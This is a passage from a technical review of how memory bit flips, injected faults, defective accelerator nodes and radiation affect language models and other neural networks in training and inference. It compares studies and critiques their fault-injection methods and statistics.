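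Studies disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models are more robust to memory faults than ordinary models. Huang and colleagues found them more robust on multiple-choice questions, because many bit flips hit weights that the model wasn't using. Sun and colleagues found them slightly less robust on such questions. They explain that an error from one expert can spread to other tokens and change which experts those tokens use in later layers. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on the size of the error. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in FP16 numbers, while Sun and colleagues flipped two per weight, so large errors were probably more common in the second study.

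### Whether larger models resist better

Sun and colleagues compared five versions of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and found no clear relationship between size and resilience to bit flips. A larger model might be expected to tolerate a flip better, since each weight contributes less to the whole. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that larger models become more vulnerable to memory faults, but their direct comparison doesn't support that.

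Chai and colleagues compared two models in each of three families and found that the larger one had fewer abnormal runs, meaning crashes or wrong outputs. But their largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters, and most abnormal runs were crashes, which may depend more on how the GPU code handles addresses than on the model's redundancy. When they measured how often an error inside a model led to a wrong output, the larger GPT2 and Qwen3 models did better by more than 40%, but the larger Llama model did about 15% worse.

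Both studies compare models at the same number of flips, which favours large models. At the same precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 21 times as much memory as one with 1.5 billion, so it should have about 21 times as many memory flips per hour. If each flip is equally likely to make either model fail, the large one will fail far more often.

### The scan of 500 random seeds

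In the scan of OPT-125M described earlier, Liu and Chen flipped each bit of the INT8 weights in the linear layers with a probability of 0.0003, instead of flipping a fixed number of bits. They ran 500 trials, each with a different random seed, and measured each damaged model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Liu and Chen counted any perplexity above 100 as a catastrophic failure.

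Most of the 500 models stayed close to their normal perplexity. Twenty-six, or 5.2%, passed 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

Liu and Chen traced some of the failed runs to single bits by narrowing down the set of flips and then testing bits individually in an otherwise intact model. The bits they traced are all in values that multiply the one unusually large activation described earlier. This pattern led them to a defence that spreads such activations out.

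The scan also allows a rough estimate of how many bits could each ruin the model alone. Suppose that every collapse came from a single critical bit and that there are *K* of them. The chance of hitting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^*K* = 0.052

which gives a *K* of about 180, or between about 120 and 260 once sampling error is included. The linear layers hold some 680 million bits, so about one in four million would be critical. One random flip would almost never ruin this model. The estimate assumes that the untraced collapses had the same kind of cause as the traced ones.

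Liu and Chen repeated the test on four larger models, with 1,000 trials each:

| Model | Average flips per trial | Catastrophic failures | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | about 32,500 |

A rate of 0.1% is one failure in 1,000 trials, so the first three models can't be ranked. One 7B model failed 34 times and the other once at almost the same number of flips, a gap much too large to be chance. Model size alone therefore can't explain how well a model tolerates random flips. Differences in the size of the models' largest activations might explain it, given what Liu and Chen found in OPT-125M.

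### Single flips that were not random

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, also report that one flipped bit can ruin a language model, in this case Qwen and DeepSeek models stored in a common file format for running models locally. However, they selected the harmful bits, using a search program that ranked bits by how strongly a flip would change the model's output. They kept the top five for each of three kinds of damage: factual errors, weaker reasoning and harmful content.

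The study used 15 random bits as a control group. Average accuracy was 57.3% with the random flips and 5.2% with the bits selected for harmful content. This is good evidence that the search finds unusually damaging bits, but weak evidence about accidents, because 15 random bits are far too few to show how often a random flip does serious harm. Even if none of the 15 had caused a collapse, the true rate could have been close to one in five. The result belongs with the attack studies, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the expected effect of a cosmic ray.

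### How injected faults differ from real ones

Injected error rates can be far higher than natural ones. At the natural rate that Li and colleagues estimated, a model with seven billion 8-bit weights would have about one flip every five weeks without error correction. Reaching the rate in Liu and Chen's scan, 3 flips per 10,000 bits, would take about 1.7 million years. These figures are only a guide to the scale, because a GPU's main memory flips at a different rate from on-chip storage. Liu and Chen describe their test as a stress protocol. It finds rare critical bits efficiently, but its 5.2% failure rate is not a forecast for any real machine.

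Fault-injection campaigns also leave out many places where faults occur. Li and colleagues excluded main memory and the circuits that control the chip. Sun and colleagues injected faults only into linear layers, which do most of the calculation. Liu and Chen left out the scales that many integer weights share.

Random injection differs most from real faults in the case of defective chips, whose errors recur and cluster in certain calculations. Injection spreads faults evenly and makes each run independent of the last. Sun and colleagues, for instance, restore the flipped bits after every run. Multiplying the damage from one random flip by the number of errors would not predict the damage from a defective chip, because repeated errors may all push an output in the same direction.

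Simulating such a defect is difficult even when its physics is known. Omland and colleagues consider a small program with ten matrix multiplications, each needing four of a chip's 16 arithmetic arrays. The chip can assign the work in about 10^46 ways, and the damage depends on which pieces run on the faulty array. They suggest simulating a best and a worst case, which would give a range for the failure probability rather than a single figure. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, avoid the problem by studying real hardware that produces silent errors.

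## Random faults injected during training

An operator can repair a bit flip in a finished model's weights by reloading the model. During training, the weights are still changing, so a wrong value can become part of the model and of every checkpoint saved afterwards. Training can also undo the damage, because each new batch of data pushes the weights back towards a lower loss. Researchers who inject faults into training therefore measure how much the loss rises after a fault and how much of that increase remains many steps later.

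### Where a fault can enter a training step

Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs *X* by its weights *W* to produce outputs *Y* = *XW*. In the backward pass, the layer receives d*Y*, the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, and does two more multiplications (ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places):

d*W* = *X*ᵀ d*Y*

d*X* = d*Y* *W*ᵀ

The weight gradient d*W* determines how the layer's own weights will change. The input gradient d*X* goes back to the layer before, which uses it as its own d*Y*. A fault can enter at five points:

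1. **Forward pass.** A wrong output changes the later layers and the loss. The GPU also keeps activations for the backward pass, so the error enters the next layer's weight gradient.
2. **Input gradient.** An error in d*X* spreads to the weight gradients of all earlier layers.
3. **Weight gradient.** An error in d*W* directly affects only one layer's weights.
4. **Averaging.** Averaging turns an error of size *E* in one machine's weight gradient into an error of *E*/*N* on all *N* machines. If the averaging itself goes wrong, machines can receive different results, and their copies of the model gradually drift apart, as *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* describes.
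5. **Optimizer.** An error can stay in the optimizer's running records after the gradient itself is gone.

Averaging gradients across machines offers little protection against the worst bit flips. Averaging over a thousand machines divides an error on one of them by a thousand, but a single flipped exponent bit can multiply a gradient value by 65,536 or more.

### How the optimizer prolongs an error

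The language-model experiments below mostly use the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight *w*, it keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g* and another, *v*, of the squared gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, one update is

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* × *m*/√*v*

where *η* is the learning rate. Altenbernd and colleagues set *β*₁ to 0.9 and *β*₂ to 0.999. If one wrong gradient dwarfs all the earlier ones, *m* becomes about 0.1*g* and √*v* about 0.032*g*. Their ratio is about 3.2 however large *g* is, so the weight moves by only 3.2 learning rates. But *m* fades slowly and keeps pushing the same way, for a total of about 32 learning rates. At the top rate of 0.001 that they used for their smallest model, the weight would move by 0.03, which is more than the size of many weights.

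After that, the weight hardly moves. A gradient 1,000 times its normal size raises *v* about a thousandfold, which cuts later updates to roughly a thirtieth of their normal size. Since *v* loses only 0.1% per step, the excess takes about 6,900 steps to fall to the normal level. With a *β*₂ of 0.95, another common setting, it would take about 210 steps, so the same fault can do much more lasting damage in one training run than in another.

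Most large runs also clip gradients. If the norm of the gradient (its length across all the weights) exceeds a limit, the program scales every entry down by the same factor. Suppose the limit is 1, the correct entries have a norm of 2, and a fault adds one entry of 10,000. After clipping, the wrong entry is about 1 and the correct entries have a norm of 0.0002. Clipping limits the error but also removes nearly everything the model would have learned in that step.

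A corrupted gradient can do more damage when training doesn't use gradient clipping. In one of Altenbernd and colleagues' runs, a single corrupted gradient made *v*, the running average of squared gradients, infinite. It stayed infinite, and because the optimizer divides by its square root, every later update was zero and training stalled. Clipping can also fail, because the gradient norm can overflow to infinity even if each gradient is finite. The scaling factor is then zero, so the optimizer receives a zero gradient for that step and moves the weights using only *m*, the running average of gradients. In a distributed run, this would discard one step's work on every machine, but Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU and did not test this.

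An earlier study of smaller networks, Yi He's thesis *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023), reports more than 2.9 million faults injected while training image classifiers, a translation model and a few other networks. Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of the faults had no significant effect on final accuracy. Most of the faulty runs ended slightly more accurate than the fault-free ones, perhaps because a little noise helps training. The harmful faults either produced infinities and NaNs or led to long declines in accuracy. Whenever accuracy declined gradually after a fault, the optimizer's records contained extremely large values in the step where the fault occurred.

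In another type of failure, training accuracy looked normal while test accuracy fell. The fault had corrupted a running variance that some normalisation layers use only during testing. The root-mean-square normalisation common in current language models does not store a running variance, so this result does not apply to those models.

### Flips inside matrix multiplications

Altenbernd and colleagues trained language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in bfloat16. Their tool flipped a bit in one input of a matrix-multiply instruction just before the GPU executed it, then restored the input afterwards. They compared each faulty run with a fault-free run that had the same random seed and data order, so without the fault the two would have ended with identical weights.

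The first experiment tested which bits matter by training the 60M model for 1,000 steps and injecting faults in about a tenth of them. Flips outside the exponent had no measurable effect, and neither did flips in the three lowest exponent bits. Flips in the next two bits raised the final loss, and flips in the top three produced NaNs.

They then injected faults into the forward and backward passes separately. Forward faults almost never changed the loss measured after training, even though some raised the model's attention scores as high as 3 × 10^20. Small spikes in the training loss disappeared immediately. Backward faults did lasting harm. Some raised the gradient norm, normally about 2 in this model, to between 100 and 10^19, and others made it infinite.

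An error in the forward pass must go through the rest of the network before it changes a weight, and normalisation or softmax may shrink it on the way. A corrupted gradient affects the weight update much more directly. Even so, every faulty run, including those with forward-pass faults, ended with different weights from its fault-free counterpart. Changing the random seed also produces different weights, so this difference alone is not evidence of harm.

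The damage depended strongly on how often the fault occurred. For a flip in the second-highest exponent bit, the 60M model gave these results:

| Share of steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity was about 74 without faults, 118 with a fault in one step out of ten, and 1,600 with one in every step. At the lowest fault rate, a run had about one faulty step, and judging by the loss, the model recovered completely. When a single fault instead lasted nine steps in a row, the final loss was 4.35.

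Altenbernd and colleagues compared sizes by training for 10,000 steps and injecting faults into the two backward calculations where faults had done the most harm. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

| Model | Runs | Loss without faults | Loss with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 12 | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350M | 6 | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3B | 3 | 3.26 | 3.34 |

These increases correspond to 8% to 13% higher perplexity. The faulty models finished at the perplexity fault-free models had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

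The smaller increase for the 1.3B model is weak evidence that large models resist faults better. It comes from three runs, and the mix of flipped bits differed slightly from the one used for the smaller models. The 1.3B model was also far from fully trained, since without faults it had not yet overtaken the 350M model.

### Faults in the parts of a transformer block

Xia and colleagues compared the components of a transformer block in more detail. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a relevance score, which determines how much of the second token's value goes into the result. An error in a query or key therefore changes how much each token contributes, while an error in a value changes the information being combined.

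The researchers trained two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M, and corrupted the output of one component in one layer at a time. At 1% of steps, they chose 100,000 numbers in that output at random and flipped four random bits in each. The test periods were 814 and 953 steps long, so each run had only about eight to ten faulty steps, but each faulty step had 400,000 bit flips. In a 16-bit format, about 25,000 of those would hit the top exponent bit.

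The researchers recorded the largest gap between the faulty and fault-free losses, and the gap at the last step. Most faults in the forward pass, including those in values and in the feed-forward layers, caused large gaps that later shrank. Faults in queries and keys caused only modest gaps at first but some of the largest at the end. Faults in normalisation outputs caused large gaps on both measures. In the backward pass, faults in nearly all components caused similarly large deviations.

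Softmax limits the effect of a wildly wrong attention score, which can explain why query and key faults do little immediate harm. Xia and colleagues argue that the resulting incorrect attention weights then change the direction of later updates. This is plausible, but they traced the errors only through the forward pass and didn't measure the effect on updates.

The forward pattern held in a different layer of SmolLM2, with 1% of each component's output corrupted, and with faults at only 0.1% of steps, or about one faulty step per run.

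Two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, were also trained from scratch, with faults in the forward and backward passes at practically every step of the test period. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, the final loss rose by 0.017 and 0.023 respectively. When each fault corrupted 100,000, training broke down and the loss was no longer finite.

### Why the two studies differ on the forward pass

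Altenbernd and colleagues found almost no lasting harm from forward faults, while Xia and colleagues found some. The main reason is probably that Xia and colleagues could count smaller changes as lasting. Altenbernd and colleagues compared their losses with the variation between ten random seeds, which was 0.006. Xia and colleagues repeated the same fault-free run and used the largest difference between the repeats, about 0.0004, as their threshold. A final gap of 0.002 would count as lasting damage in Xia and colleagues' study but would fall within the normal variation in Altenbernd and colleagues' study.

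The two studies also differed in how much data they corrupted and how often. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at once, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit position in the inputs that a small part of the GPU was handling. These amounts are hard to convert into each other because one wrong input can affect several outputs. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults in a tenth of steps, compared with a hundredth for Xia and colleagues.

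The fault models overlap only partly. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults only into matrix multiplications, so they could not measure the effect of a faulty normalisation step. They also grouped faults by GPU program and identified five programs used in the forward pass. A block of their model contains more than five multiplications, so some programs must have performed more than one of them. A result for one program may therefore not isolate the effect of faults in the queries and keys.

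Training length explains little, since both comparisons ran for roughly 800 to 1,000 steps. But they covered different stages of training. Altenbernd and colleagues started from random weights, and their learning rate rose throughout the test. Xia and colleagues began injecting faults after about 1,000 steps. Neither experiment shows whether a small gap would last to the end of a full training run.

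The results are therefore compatible. Most damage from forward faults fades, but query and key faults can leave a small amount that a coarser measurement misses. Its importance depends on its size. A gap just above Xia and colleagues' threshold would raise perplexity by about 0.05%, much less than changing the random seed can.

### Faults that last for a whole run

A defective GPU can keep making errors for as long as it is in use. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al.) simulated such defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU by fixing individual signals at 0 or 1. It collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong output and used those that escaped the chip's own checks. The errors were often clustered. For example, one defect corrupted small patches of a matrix, and another corrupted a whole row.

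They then reproduced these patterns in 7,664 training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. When the fault was active in up to 1% of steps, the final perplexity did not differ measurably from the fault-free value of 28.54. Damage appeared when the fault was active in 5% of steps or more. Even with a fault in every step, the median FP16 run ended at 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs reached about 192 or more, so the median is a poor guide to the risk from a particular defect.

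Number formats changed the type of failure. For the smaller model, the outcomes across all fault rates were:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed | Training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit floating point) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

*LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient format, which is true only among runs that finish. FP8 has the smallest share of runs that end with a normal model of the three formats. It does have one advantage, because an operator will notice a failed run but may miss a slightly worse model.

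At the same fault rates, faults in forward outputs and input gradients caused failure rates of about 60%, while faults in weight gradients did little harm. The researchers credit momentum and averaging across GPUs for the difference. Averaging can't fully explain it, because forward errors also reach the other GPUs only through averaged gradients. How far an error spreads within the model probably matters more, since a wrong weight gradient stays in one layer while the other errors can affect many.

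Altenbernd and colleagues studied a different kind of fault, which explains why their results seem to contradict the high failure rate for forward faults. Training has less chance to recover from a defect that corrupts whole patches of an output, sometimes in every step, than from a flip in one input.

In some runs, the loss stayed close to normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model. The researchers tested some of the larger bfloat16 models on children's-book passages with missing words and on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Models with nearly normal perplexity still scored lower than fault-free ones. This is some of the little direct evidence that faults during language-model training can reduce task accuracy without obviously changing the loss, although it comes from a small, old model.

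Yi He's thesis also includes permanent faults but reports milder effects, with 93.3% to 95.2% of 102,800 injections causing no significant loss of accuracy. Those experiments used a different chip design and three smaller networks, and counted only significant changes in accuracy or training time. *LLM-PRISM* counted a run as changed even when its perplexity differed by just over 1%.

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest fault-injection campaign on language-model training, described in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*. According to *LLM-PRISM*, it covers more than 300,000 runs with transient faults in the forward pass, the gradients and the optimizer state. The reported total of over 5,000 hours averages about one minute per run, compared with an hour and a half in *LLM-PRISM*. Runs that short can show crashes and immediate loss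 spikes but are poorly suited to finding gradual damage.

### From stress tests to large training runs

Most of these experiments are stress tests that inject faults at high rates into small models, and the results do not predict how much accuracy a training run for the most capable models would lose. Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about every 100 steps, which for their 1.3B model was one every 19 minutes on a single GPU. They cite Google's estimate of one disruption from silent corruption every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models. That is 500 to 1,000 times less often, and it applies to a whole training system.

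Dividing the measured damage by such a factor would not give a reliable forecast either, because the damage is not proportional to the fault rate. In the 60M model, raising the rate from 1 in 100 steps to 1 in 10 increased the excess loss about sixteenfold, from 0.03 to 0.47. Raising it tenfold again, to one fault per step, increased the excess loss only about sevenfold. At low rates, training has time to recover between faults, so the damage may be much smaller than a proportional estimate.

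Model size adds further uncertainty because a larger run averages over more machines, which dilutes moderate errors, but also uses more chips for longer, which gives faults more chances to occur. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) found that the harm from real defective machines depended on the learning rate, the stage of training and the model's size. One machine made no errors when training the default model but produced NaNs with a wider one, so whether a fault appears in a small test can depend on the model being trained.

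## Experiments on defective and irradiated chips

Researchers who inject faults have to decide in advance what a fault looks like. They can avoid that decision by training models on machines already known to give wrong results, or by running models on working chips in a particle beam. Altenbernd and colleagues simulated their faults because training on faulty hardware is rarely feasible and hard to control. Ma and colleagues were able to train on faulty hardware because a cloud provider lent them machines that had failed its own tests.

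### Fifteen rejected machines

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 nodes that had failed through silent data corruption and 15 healthy ones. Each node is a server with several accelerator chips. The provider tests every node on installation and again when a customer returns it. One test is a short training run whose outputs must match stored correct values. Some of the failed nodes had passed at first and began to fail only after use in training.

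Two healthy machines can give slightly different results because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Ma and colleagues fixed this order with the XLA compiler and confirmed that all the healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference on a defective node came from its hardware.

One wrong value also makes everything calculated from it wrong, so a simple count of wrong values would count the same fault many times. To prevent this, they trained the same model on a defective and a healthy node side by side and corrected the defective one at different points:

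1. To study single calculations, they compared the outputs of every attention and feed-forward step, in both passes, and overwrote the defective node's values with the healthy ones.
2. To study gradients, they let errors build up within a training step, then overwrote the weights after the update.
3. To study the finished model, they corrected nothing.

They defined three measures. Mismatch frequency is the share of compared values that differ. Mismatch severity is the average relative error, |*y*′ − *y*| / |*y*|, over the values that differ, where *y* is the healthy result and *y*′ the defective one. For each node they report the worst severity across its chips, layers and steps. The noise-to-signal ratio compares the whole gradient *g*′ on the defective node with the correct gradient *g*:

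max over all steps of ‖*g*′ − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the norm.

### Wrong values and wrong gradients

Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors in the first experiment, which trained a 16-layer language model for 4,500 steps. Their error rates differed greatly, with Node 11 getting 2.9% of values wrong in the forward pass of attention and Node 14 about 6 in 100 billion. Errors also came in bursts. Node 7 usually computed attention correctly but had occasional spikes in errors, while Nodes 10 and 11 had their highest error rates in the first few steps, probably because starting a run loads the system more heavily.

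Some of the wrong values were far from the correct ones. Severity reached 1,120 on Node 10 in the forward pass and about 10^13 on Node 9 in the backward pass. This measure can overstate an error because it divides by the correct value, so even a small wrong value gives a huge ratio when the correct gradient is almost zero. That may explain the figure for Node 9, whose gradient error never exceeded 1.7% in the second experiment.

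The second experiment used a 32-layer model with about eight billion parameters. Node 11 had the worst noise-to-signal ratio, 5.1%, and no other node exceeded 3.7%. An error of 5.1% can change the gradient's direction by at most 3 degrees. But the ratio is calculated over all eight billion values together, so a low ratio doesn't rule out the isolated huge errors that did harm in injection experiments. If the whole error fell on one weight, that weight's gradient would be off by about 4,500 times the typical size.

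| Node | Wrong values, forward attention | Worst gradient noise | CosmosQA accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | none | 90.79% |
| 6 | 2 in a billion | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 89.97% |
| 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 90.61% |
| 12 | none | 0.2% | 90.79% |
| 14 | 6 in 100 billion | 3.7% | 89.74% |

### Normal loss, different weights

In the third experiment, the eight-billion-parameter model trained for 2,500 steps without correction. The loss on every defective node stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy node, but the weights moved steadily away from the healthy node's weights. Node 13 matched the healthy node exactly until step 450, then drifted quickly.

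Most nodes' weights drifted at similar rates, although the nodes' error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault only starts the drift, and that training's sensitivity to small changes then drives it. If so, the distance between the weights is a poor measure of harm. The normal loss is only moderately reassuring, because the run covered 2.5% of a 100,000-step schedule and the learning rate was still rising for most of the run.

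### Fine-tuning and the model that scored zero

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy and disagreement, which is the share of test questions that a model answered differently from the model fine-tuned on healthy hardware. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning on healthy hardware with the data in a different random order.

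| Questions | Accuracy, healthy | Accuracy, healthy with new order | Accuracy, defective nodes | Disagreement, new order | Highest disagreement, defective nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% | 89.7–90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 87.9% | 84.2–88.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
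| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.3% | 89.9–90.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 87.6% | 87.1–88.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

The figures for defective nodes leave out two runs that collapsed, both on Node 6. One scored 0% on CosmosQA, compared with 90.79% on healthy hardware, and the other scored 0% on RACE. Guessing would have scored above 0%, so these models had probably stopped giving valid answers.

Of the 90 runs on defective nodes, 28 gave exactly the same answers as the healthy model. Another 60 differed, but mostly by no more than the run with reordered data did. Ma and colleagues make this claim about disagreement in general, but on ScienceQA six nodes disagreed with the healthy model more than the reordered run did. The comparison is also weak because it relies on a single reordered run. Accuracy on ScienceQA did not suffer, and the largest accuracy loss outside the two collapses was 2.75 percentage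 points, for Node 3 on MathQA.

The CosmosQA collapse on Node 6 followed a loss spike near the end of training, which left no time to recover. Nodes 4 and 7 also had spikes on that task, but theirs came partway through and training recovered. Gradient clipping was on throughout but did not prevent the collapse. An operator would notice a model that scores zero and could return to an earlier checkpoint, but could easily mistake a drop of two or three points for ordinary variation.

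Node 6 had looked like one of the milder cases because it made few errors in single calculations and its gradient noise peaked at 0.4%. Node 11, the noisiest node, produced the best OpenbookQA score. A node's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do, since one badly placed error seems to matter more than millions of ordinary ones.

### What the measurements leave out

Comparing results changes how often the faults occur. In the first experiment, Node 14 made attention errors in only one brief burst over some 4,000 steps. In the second, its gradients were wrong at every step. Nodes 2, 3 and 12 made no errors in the first experiment but some in the second. Ma and colleagues explain that frequent comparisons leave the chips idle for longer, and a defective chip makes fewer errors under a lighter load. The second experiment also did about 32 times as much calculation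 per step, with twice the layers and 16 times the batch size, which must account for part of the change. The error rates measured for single calculations therefore probably underestimate the rates in ordinary training.

Each model also trained entirely on one defective node. In a large run, that node would be one of hundreds or thousands, so averaging across nodes would dilute its moderate errors. The models were small compared with those in the largest runs, and the experiments were short. Ma and colleagues saw loss spikes only in fine-tuning, and suggest that spikes might also have appeared in pretraining with a longer run or a larger model.

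The choice of machines adds a bias that is harder to correct. All 15 had failed the provider's tests, so the experiment provides no evidence about defects that those tests miss. The researchers had no physical access to the nodes and could not identify the faulty parts.

### A second set of defective machines

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* describes later experiments by three of the same researchers, who trained models on 12 defective nodes and varied the training settings. Their default model had 24 layers and trained for 5,000 steps. They counted a node as significantly worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy node's.

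| Learning rate | *β*₂ | Healthy loss | Worst defective node | Nodes significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | +3.08% | 6 |

With stable settings, the defects did almost no harm. With *β*₂ at 0.999, the worst node's loss rose by 0.085, which raised perplexity by about 9%. Given how Adam works, a high *β*₂ should make damage last, although the healthy run was also less stable at this setting. The highest learning rate gave the best result on healthy hardware but the only divergence on defective hardware. Tuning for the lowest loss may therefore lead an operator to the settings that tolerate faults least.

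Training was most vulnerable early on. When the researchers trained on a healthy node for 2,000 steps at the highest learning rate and then switched to the defective nodes, the worst final loss was 0.05% above normal. But with a *β*₂ of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.002, runs on five defective nodes finished significantly worse even though they had started from a healthy checkpoint at step 3,000.

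The researchers also examined the node that produced NaNs when training a wide model. When they skipped every step that contained a NaN, the run still diverged after 1,500 steps because the gradients were already growing out of control. Limiting each gradient value didn't prevent the NaNs. The study reports only the loss, so it can't show whether the nodes with nearly normal losses produced models that were worse at particular tasks.

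### Neural networks in a neutron beam

Beam tests expose working chips to intense radiation. At sea level, about 13 neutrons from cosmic rays cross each square centimetre every hour. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, used beams in Britain and the United States that deliver about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, nearly a billion times the natural rate, with a similar mix of energies. Their tests were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. They kept errors below one per thousand runs so that two particles would rarely affect the same run.

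Researchers tested two Nvidia GPUs, the K40 and the newer V100, by running a classifier and several networks that find objects in images. They called a silent error critical if it changed the classes or the objects detected, and tolerable if it changed only the underlying numbers. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every configuration.

| Network and GPU | ECC | Critical share of silent errors |
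|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1, K40 | off | 8% |
| YOLOv1, K40 | on | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN, K40 | off | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN, K40 | on | 25% |
| YOLOv3 in FP16, V100 | on | 21% |
| YOLOv3 in 32-bit, V100 | on | 27% |

The share of silent errors that are critical rises with ECC because ECC corrects flips in the GPU's on-chip memories, many of which a network would have tolerated, but leaves errors from the arithmetic and control circuits. How much ECC helps overall is unclear from the paper. The reported figure is a 21% reduction in YOLOv1's silent error rate, which would make critical errors six times as frequent as without ECC. If ECC instead cut the rate to 21% of its former level, critical errors would become about 60% more frequent for YOLOv1 and about a third less frequent for Faster R-CNN. That reading fits better with the paper's statement that ECC can reduce errors by an order of magnitude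 but does little against critical ones.

The researchers also ran plain matrix multiplications in the beam to see how a particle affects the arithmetic. A single particle usually corrupted several numbers in the result, often a whole rectangular block. A GPU processes calculations in groups of 32 threads that share control circuits, so a fault in one of these circuits can corrupt the results of the whole group. *LLM-PRISM* found similar patches and rows of errors in its simulations of permanent defects.

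These patterns are a problem for experiments that flip one bit at a time. When the researchers injected faults into YOLOv3 in software, a mixture that included random values and group-wide errors caused 3.5 times as many critical errors as single flips did in FP16, and 8.7 times as many in 32-bit numbers. The mixture came close to the beam results, but the researchers chose its proportions themselves and injected faults only on images that had produced critical errors in the beam. The experiment is therefore better evidence that single flips understate the harm than it is of the exact factor.

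The paper reports its error rates only relative to one another, to protect commercially sensitive information, so readers can't use them to work out the number of errors per year. The tests also left out main memory.

Beam tests on Google's Coral, a small tensor processing unit (TPU) for devices such as cameras, found less severe effects. Luiz Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, found a high error rate, but most errors only slightly changed the output of a convolution, the main calculation in many image networks, and did not change the detected objects or classes. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues later ran six vision transformers on the same kind of chip, with an exposure that de Laune (2025), in *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*, puts at 250 million years of atmospheric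 neutrons. Adding attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel, affected the failure rate much more than enlarging each head.

Most beam tests run models that have already been trained. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) also tested a network while it was still learning. The small network, whose neurons communicate by pulses, ran on a reprogrammable chip and recognised handwritten digits. Its accuracy stayed at about 82% in runs of about 20 minutes, with or without learning. In two of six four-hour runs with learning switched on, accuracy dropped suddenly and sharply. There were no long runs without learning, so the result doesn't show whether learning made the damage worse.

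### Protons and data centres in orbit

Google is exploring data centres on solar-powered satellites, where radiation is far stronger than on the ground. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) exposed Google's Trillium TPU, a data-centre chip, to a beam of 67 MeV protons while it ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer model. They estimate that a well-shielded chip in the planned low orbit would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

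Radiation also causes gradual damage. The memory beside the processor began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the mission dose. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad.

Temporary errors were more frequent. The chip produced one silent error per 14 to 20 rad, depending on the workload, mostly from its logic and on-chip memory. About once per 44 rad, the main memory had an error that ECC could detect but not correct. At 150 rad a year, each chip would have roughly nine silent errors and three or four uncorrectable memory errors annually.

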